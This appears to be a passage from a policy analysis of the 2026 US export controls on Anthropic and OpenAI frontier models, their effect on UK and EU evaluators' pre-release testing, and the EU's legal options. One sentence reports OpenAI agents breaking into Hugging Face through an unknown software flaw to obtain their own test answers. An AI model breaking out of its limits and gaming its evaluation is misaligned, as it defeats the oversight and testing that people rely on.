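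The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an export might help a foreign military intelligence service.

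Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Other lawyers doubted that the rules fit the way people use a model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but when a doctor in Munich asks Fable 5 to summarise a research article, she receives only the summary. The weights stay on the servers, and she learns nothing about how the model works.

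An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the model's answers could be the exported technology, since some might contain controlled technical information. That would solve the problem of release, because users receive the answers. But Commerce required a licence for the two models and did not specify any controlled answers. The answers also don't exist until someone asks for them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for Commerce, has said that potential access is not a release. In principle, Commerce could have tried instead to classify the models themselves on its list of controlled items.

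This argument is stronger for ordinary users than for regulators, because white-box access is much closer to receiving technology than reading a chatbot's answer is. The deeper the access the AI Office demands, the stronger the American case for requiring a licence will probably be.

Commerce's process was also open to question. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A challenger could reply that section 4817 concerns technologies identified through an interagency process. But Anthropic complied with the order instead of challenging it, and Commerce withdrew the controls before a court could settle these questions.

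### From a ban to a list of partners

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. A source told Reuters that there were more than 100 of them, including many of the largest US companies. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access now depended on a person's employer rather than their nationality, so British engineers at AISI could not use Mythos 5 even though those at a listed American bank could.

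On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a "short-term step".

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to foreign partners. Since the export controls no longer applied, foreign access to Mythos 5 seemed to depend on an understanding between the company and the White House.

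Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, provide computing power for their tests and send them its threat reports before publication. In the announcement, the company expressed hope for global coordination but made no similar promises to foreign governments. Bove (2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

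In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating who received new models, including through the partner lists that Constantin describes. In the same article, a White House official denied approving companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, because a government can let a company choose its release date and still decide who is on the list, which matters more to a foreign evaluator than the date.

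### What evaluators lost in June

As Anthropic described it, the directive made no exception for public evaluators. AISI had been testing Fable 5's safeguards shortly before the launch but could no longer lawfully use the model without a licence. The EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it days earlier. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, so evaluators could not have got around it by visiting the company.

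CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Foreign authorities could not lawfully repeat those tests before Fable 5 went back on sale in their countries, so they had to rely on what Anthropic and the US government told them.

The interruption was short for most customers but would have seriously disrupted an evaluation. A foreign team that had begun the Code of Practice's minimum of 20 business days with Fable 5 on 9 June would have worked for four days, lost the next 12, and had four left when the model came back. The new filter would also have made some of the team's early results out of date. An agreement with the company could have given the team extra days afterwards, but it could not have kept the model available during the ban.

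Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes does not make the United States better prepared for a crisis, because it weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need. This argument is most persuasive for AISI, which had already tested these models and had years of experience handling them, and weaker for a body that has not yet shown it can keep a dangerous model secure.

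### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had given ENISA access to Mythos 5 and that the agency was testing it. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

This access appears to have been voluntary. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the AI Act, which gives ENISA no power to demand a model. He gave no details of the terms, such as how long ENISA could keep the model, whether it could switch off the remaining safeguards, or whether it could share its findings with the AI Office. If ENISA cannot share them, its tests may help protect European networks but will do little to enforce the Act. RUSI says that AI companies are reluctant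 to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and a company might choose ENISA because its tests do not lead directly to a fine.

The US government's role is also unclear. Anthropic had said since June that it was coordinating with the government about foreign partners, so it probably had at least its tacit consent.

By September the AI Office could have tried to compel access instead, arguing that Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5, which was on the EU market. Voluntary access for ENISA spared both sides a dispute over that, but it meant a long wait. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) compares the timing with that of the first partners, who had received Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic had released Mythos 5's successor nine days before the Commission's announcement.

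| Model | Release | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Published a test in April | Received an offer in early June, which the US directive blocked |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release | Had Mythos 5 by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Did not receive it before release | Did not have it on 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested it before release | Had it by 10 September |

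### Britain loses early access and regains it

The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model withheld from AISI before launch. Anthropic had said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add others. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

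On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

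AISI had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, so the policy can't have meant that Britain always had to wait until after launch. Perhaps the US government finished its own tests of those models early enough for AISI to follow. If so, the harm to AISI depends mainly on how long before release the American tests end. AISI can still do useful work if they end a month before, but if they end the day before, it can only examine a model that customers already have.

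Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for frontier AI auditing, was more concerned about safety. He noted that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, so the US policy made AISI wait for a weaker team. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, complained that AISI "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

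On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the reversal restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters could not get an immediate comment from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). But by December AISI had published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which supports the reports that its access was restored. McBride's prediction has so far proved too pessimistic, though he was looking two years ahead.

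Butcher calls the White House's instruction an order, while most other reports call it a request. Even a request would have had much the same effect as an order, because Anthropic had already been through one export ban that summer and had good reason to fear another.

### The cryptography findings

In December, two companies took an important discovery to the US government first. Foreign governments therefore depended on Washington, although this time nobody had barred them from a model.

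On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms or explain their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

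On 2 December, before the public knew the reason, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from a US briefing, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency confirmed that the findings were new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, so the briefing must have been fairly detailed. It too saw no immediate threat.

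The companies had good reason to tell very few people. But European banks and hospitals rely on widely used encryption as much as American ones do, and their governments had no independent way to learn of the weaknesses. The AI Office could not have found them by testing public models, since the companies found them with unreleased models, which the AI Act may not cover. Britain could find out through its close intelligence relationship with the United States, but a government without such a relationship would have had to wait until the US government or the companies chose to tell it.

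### How far foreign evaluators depend on Washington

The US government can end a foreign evaluator's access within hours and without warning. It doesn't need a strong legal case, because the evaluator loses the model as soon as the company complies, and a court might take months to decide whether the order was lawful. The requests about GPT-5.6 and AISI suggest that the government may not need a formal order either. Even if a foreign government persuaded an American court to narrow the export rules, an informal request from the White House could still end its access.

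Access also came back each time, at least in part. Commerce lifted the directive in under three weeks, and the White House dropped its request about AISI within about three weeks of the first reports. Close allies with something to offer may be able to negotiate, as Britain did. But an evaluation team that doesn't know whether it will have a model next month can't easily justify hiring specialists or building a practice network for it.

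Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, excluding allied evaluators removes people who might find a model's dangers, while hostile countries could still steal it.

RUSI expects the restrictions to push other countries to develop their own AI or adopt the Chinese models that anyone can download. A group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a British frontier model. Such projects could make a country's businesses less dependent on the United States, but they would not solve the regulator's problem, because someone in Europe has to be able to test American models as long as European hospitals use them.

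The US measures restricted the use of models but did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from giving the AI Office documents about their safety practices. The events of 2026 did not test the AI Office's power to compel access, because Commerce lifted the directive a month before that power began and ENISA received its models by agreement. AISI had no legal right to the models it lost, so Anthropic could grant the White House's request without breaking British law. A provider that refused to comply with an access decision from the Commission would risk a fine, which it would have to weigh against the penalties for defying the US government.

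## What the EU can do when a provider faces conflicting orders

Suppose the AI Office demands the weights of an American provider's model that can break into hospital networks. The Commission's access decision gives the provider three weeks to hand them over. A few days later, the US Commerce Department forbids the provider to disclose the weights to any foreigner. The provider now cannot comply with EU law without breaking US law.

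Such an order would probably have a firmer basis in American law than the June 2026 directive, which covered any use of the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks this power now. President Biden's AI rule, by contrast, expressly controlled weights, so the US government would have a stronger case against white-box access than against API access.

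### Levers over a company with no weights in Europe

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. Providers of free open-source models are exempt unless the models pose systemic risk. The Commission can request documents from the representative, but the representative will rarely have the model's weights.

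The representative must also resign, and tell the AI Office why, if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. A provider that defied an access decision could lose its representative and would then have to appoint another to comply with Article 54. If it didn't, the Commission could order it to appoint one, or could restrict the model. But the resignation would leave the AI Office with nobody in Europe whose job is to answer its questions.

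Article 101 of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), provides for fines only on the providers of general-purpose models, not on their representatives. Friedl (2025) writes that representatives also risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the article he cites covers representatives for high-risk AI systems.

Because the fine ceiling depends on worldwide turnover, a company cannot lower it by booking its sales outside Europe. National courts in the EU can enforce a Commission fine against bank accounts and other assets there, including money that European customers owe the company, so a company with large European sales would have to pay. But American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines, so a company with no customers or assets in Europe could ignore the fine.

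The Commission can act more effectively against delay under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which deals with companies that foreign governments support unfairly. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*, the Commission can charge a company that obstructs an inspection up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would pay about €2.7 million a day. After about seven months, the total would exceed €600 million, the maximum fine for that company under the AI Act. The AI Act has no daily rate, so a provider can work out in advance the most it would pay for one refusal.

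Excluding a model from the market is the heaviest sanction, but it does not remove every risk the model poses. The Next Web reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to get the answers to their own test. The internal research model involved was not on sale, so banning its sale in Europe would not have prevented the break-in. A criminal outside the EU could also use a banned model to attack a hospital in Munich.

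The hospital would also lose a tool for finding its weaknesses. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued in June that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, replies that defenders need the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Both have a point, but a ban affects lawful users much more reliably than it affects attackers.

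### Whether a foreign ban excuses a refusal

The closest European case concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024, Commission inspectors visited its Polish and Dutch offices and asked for employees' mailboxes, 21 of them according to Van Bael & Bellis (2026). The emails were stored on the parent company's servers in China. The subsidiaries said handing them over could be a crime there and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the Commission's decision.

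In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court rejected Nuctech's application. He reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information from abroad when conduct there has substantial effects in the EU. Otherwise, companies could defeat an investigation by storing their data elsewhere. He assessed the Commission's decision under EU law, not Chinese law. He also noted that Nuctech had not shown that it had sought permission from the Chinese authorities or suggested another way to supply the information.

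An AI provider could learn from this by applying for an American licence as soon as the access decision arrived and offering the AI Office another kind of test while it waited. Junck, Simon and colleagues think the ruling matters for other areas of EU enforcement too, but the ruling covered only whether to suspend the request. The General Court heard the main case in April 2026, almost two years after Nuctech brought it, and does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

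The comparison with weights is imperfect. Nuctech's European staff used those mailboxes for their daily work, whereas a provider's Dublin office may never have had access to the weights. A thief could also do far more harm with the weights of a hacking model than with old emails. The Commission would have an easier case on jurisdiction, however, because the AI Act applies directly to a foreign provider that places a model on the EU market.

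On 15 May 2026, China's justice ministry made Nuctech's dilemma worse by declaring the Commission's request improper and forbidding anyone to comply with it. Mei (2026), in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, explains that people who comply risk fines, lawsuits and a ban on doing business with Chinese companies. Nuctech can apply to the ministry for an exemption. Mei argues that EU law recognises no defence of "foreign sovereign compulsion", so the Commission could still fine the company.

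In 2012, days after the Commission opened a competition case against the gas company Gazprom, President Putin similarly barred companies like Gazprom from giving information to foreign authorities without permission (BBC News' *Putin signs decree 'to protect' Gazprom*). Russian authorities had to refuse permission if disclosure threatened the country's economic interests (OSW's *Vladimir Putin issues a decree ‘in defence’ of Gazprom* (2012)). The EU's competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, said that the investigation would continue "without any special limitations" (Energia.gr's *Moscow Decree Changes Nothing In Gazprom Probe Says EU* (2012)). The case ended in 2018 with binding commitments and no fine.

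The Commission could stay calm about Gazprom because it had already searched gas companies' offices in the EU, and Gazprom's European customers had copies of their contracts. Customers of a closed AI model don't have copies of its weights. Gazprom also depended on pipelines to Europe, while an AI company can switch off a model for a whole continent within hours.

American courts have considered the same excuse from European companies. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against disclosing evidence abroad did not prevent American judges from ordering it. The Court said judges should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information comes from, whether it is available another way, and which country's interests would suffer more. On this basis, judges have often ordered disclosure despite objections under European privacy law. When Microsoft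 resisted a warrant for emails stored in Dublin, Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data wherever they store it.

The Commission could fairly remind Washington of this record. But while a company can often remove names from an email or limit who reads it, nobody can black out the dangerous part of a model's weights. American courts have also sometimes accepted foreign law as an excuse. In *Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that a Swiss company should not lose its case for failing to produce documents that Swiss law barred it from producing, since it had tried in good faith to comply.

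The EU's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits European companies from complying with listed US sanctions, such as those on Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group Deutsche Telekom earned about half its turnover in the United States, cut off an Iranian bank's phone lines. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case in 2021 that the prohibition applied even without a direct US order, but that judges must consider the losses a company would suffer from US penalties.

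The statute would not help the AI Office much, because the statute's list does not include the US export controls used in June. The Commission could add them, but the statute mainly binds European companies, and a European subsidiary cannot hand over weights it does not have. The ruling may be more useful to the provider, which could argue that the threat of US penalties should reduce its fine.

### The same model sold, withdrawn or never offered

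Which side gives way depends on what each stands to lose. A hypothetical provider has an annual turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU.

**If the model is on sale in the EU,** the Commission is in its strongest position. It can demand the weights, fine the company up to €600 million for refusing, and restrict or withdraw the model. The American ban probably would not excuse the refusal, because a refusal is intentional even if another government ordered it, but the Act's proportionality requirement might reduce the fine. Anyone who wilfully breaks the American export rules risks up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would accept that risk to save their company €600 million, and Anthropic obeyed the June directive at once.

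The company would therefore almost certainly withhold the weights. The Commission would then probably accept more limited access, such as fine-tuning through an API and a version without safeguards, which would let it answer most of its questions about the hospital model. If the company refused that too, the Commission would find it much easier to justify a fine or a ban.

**If the company withdraws the model,** it gives up sales to avoid the demand. Leaving the EU entirely would cost this company €4 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine, so it would be more likely to withdraw only that model. The Commission could still fine it for having refused access while the model was on the market, and collect the fine from its remaining European business. The model's documentation would also remain useful, because the representative must keep it for ten years.

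It is less clear whether the Commission could still demand access to a model after it leaves the EU market. The Act does not expressly end that power, but systemic risk under the Act depends partly on a model's reach in the EU, and a withdrawn model has little reach there. The Commission would probably keep the documents, perhaps impose a fine, and give up on testing the model.

**If the company never offered the model in the EU,** the Commission usually has no power to demand it, apart from the disputed cases of internal use. The Commission could argue that a model able to attack a Munich hospital from California has substantial effects in Europe, and the court accepted this kind of argument in Nuctech's case. That would help show that international law allows the EU to act, but the Commission would still need a power that the AI Act doesn't give it. The provider could refuse without risking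 a fine, and the Commission would have to rely on questions about the company's other models and on whatever the US government chose to share.

### A deal over Chinese audits

The United States faced a similar refusal and eventually got most of what it wanted. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States. For years China refused to let the board inspect auditors in China, citing state secrets and national sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares after three consecutive years without inspections.

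The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022. Chinese companies' auditors made their papers available in Hong Kong, where more than 30 American inspectors worked for about two months. The inspectors chose which audits to examine, interviewed staff and saw complete papers, with special viewing arrangements for some sensitive data. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

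A fixed deadline, a credible threat and an acceptable location all contributed to this result. The EU could also set a deadline and offer an acceptable location, but its threat would be weaker. China wanted its companies to keep access to American investors, and the United States could do without their shares. European hospitals and banks use American models every day, so banning those models would hurt the EU itself. The deal also did not bind companies that left the American market. Two weeks before it, five large state-owned Chinese companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI company might similarly withdraw its most sensitive model from the EU.

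### Ways to avoid the conflict

Testing on the provider's premises would reduce the risk of theft, but European officials would still need a licence under an order like the June directive.

The Commission could appoint American experts instead. The implementing regulation sets no nationality requirement for independent experts, and a ban on foreigners would not stop Americans from examining the weights. Reporting to Brussels would be harder for them. A finding that the model can break into a hospital network might be harmless to share, but the technical evidence behind it might need an export licence. The US government could also pressure the experts to say nothing. The Commission would have trouble defending a fine with evidence it could not see.

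Security clearances would address a different objection, that foreign evaluators might leak what they learn. Since 2007, an agreement between the EU and the United States has governed how each protects classified information received from the other, but it does not oblige either to share any. Clearances can take months, so the AI Office would need to obtain them before a dispute began.

An exemption in the American rules would solve more of the problem. The US Commerce Department could write another letter like the one of 26 June, this time naming the AI Office, ENISA and the UK AI Security Institute. There is some precedent, since American export rules already make some exceptions for the agencies of cooperating governments.

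The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU discussed access with the White House after the directive. Britain's request for an exemption failed, but the EU's chances may be better than that suggests. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the directive was not aimed at Europe, and that US officials probably used export controls because no other legal tool was immediately available. If so, they may not strongly object to exempting a few public evaluators with good security.

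The US Commerce Department could withdraw a letter as quickly as it issued one. A treaty would last longer but would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. The CLOUD Act, which lets the US government make agreements with other countries on access to data, is a possible model for something in between. Britain signed such an agreement in 2019, and it took effect three years later. An agreement on AI evaluations could follow the same pattern, but several generations of models might be released before it took effect.

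If the AI Office cannot test a model, it might use another government's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be the natural place to share them, but its members have so far concentrated on comparing methods. An early joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download, so nobody had to negotiate access. Results from a closed model are harder to share because an institute's agreement with the company may forbid disclosing them.

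One compromise, which would need the US government's agreement, would be for the AI Office to write the tests and the American or British institute to run them. The AI Office could include some tasks with known results to check that the institute had run the tests properly. This would be better than relying on a summary of tests that someone else had chosen, but it would not replace a full investigation, since the AI Office could not easily follow up a surprising answer.

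The Commission has begun to prepare for closer cooperation. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* promises a European blueprint for deciding who gets access to advanced models and on what terms, which would also serve as a basis for agreement with other countries. It also announces a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. Both could help persuade Washington that European evaluators can handle a dangerous model safely.

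European frontier models would let the AI Office work without American permission, but only on those models. They would also be very expensive to build. Commission President von der Leyen said in November that Europe planned seven large computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Shamir notes that Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 and still had not matched OpenAI or Anthropic.

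Shamir also thinks European computing centres could give Europe leverage. American companies are short of computing power, and if they depended on data centres in Europe, Washington would have more to lose by cutting Europe off. He would combine this with the influence of countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry, including the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries could also agree on common evaluations. The strategy is plausible in the long term, but the location of the servers would not protect an evaluator from an order like the June directive, because an American company must obey American law wherever it keeps its computers.

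### Trade pressure and a global agreement

The Commission would also have to consider how an access decision might hurt Europe's trade. President Trump has repeatedly threatened tariffs over EU rules that affect American technology companies. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a fine on Google by several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns, then fined the company €2.95 billion. Trump then threatened a trade investigation in response. After the Commission fined X €120 million that December, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country.

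These cases suggest that pressure can delay the Commission but may not stop it. An access decision might be more sensitive than a fine because the US government could present it as a demand for a national security asset. The Commission could reduce the political risk by starting with a model already on sale and asking for less than the model's weights.

Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that the US also wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. They could make an exemption for public evaluators a condition of joining, but the US might press them to limit the AI Act in return.

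The EU has renewed its efforts to reach a global agreement on AI. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that officials hope the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November will make a deal easier. Von der Leyen thinks working with Congress could help but will take time, and Virkkunen is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the three non-profits behind the open letter urge the EU to support it. EU leaders plan to return to AI governance in February 2027.

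A new Congress could add an exemption for allied evaluators to one of the bills on frontier AI. But the president could veto the bill, and his administration will continue to run export controls. A general agreement on AI safety might not help the AI Office either unless it dealt specifically with access, because governments can promise to cooperate on dangerous models and still disagree about who may see the weights.

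### What would settle the matter

If a provider challenged an access decision in court, the case would show whether EU judges think a US ban excuses a refusal, and how much it reduces a fine. The court could rule quickly on whether to suspend the decision, as it did within eleven weeks in Nuctech's case. A final judgment would take much longer but would guide later cases. The Commission would have the best chance of winning if it chose a model on sale in the EU, showed why more limited access was not enough and gave the provider time to seek a US licence. Even if the Commission won, the judgment would not bind the US government, and the provider might pay the fine and still withhold the weights.

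A written exemption from the United States would do more to give evaluators access to the model. To be dependable, it would have to name the public bodies it covered, include their staff and contractors of every nationality, and apply to future models without a new request each time. It would also have to state whether evaluators may inspect weights or only use an API, and what they may report to their own authorities. The United States would have to give enough notice before withdrawing access for evaluators to finish a test.
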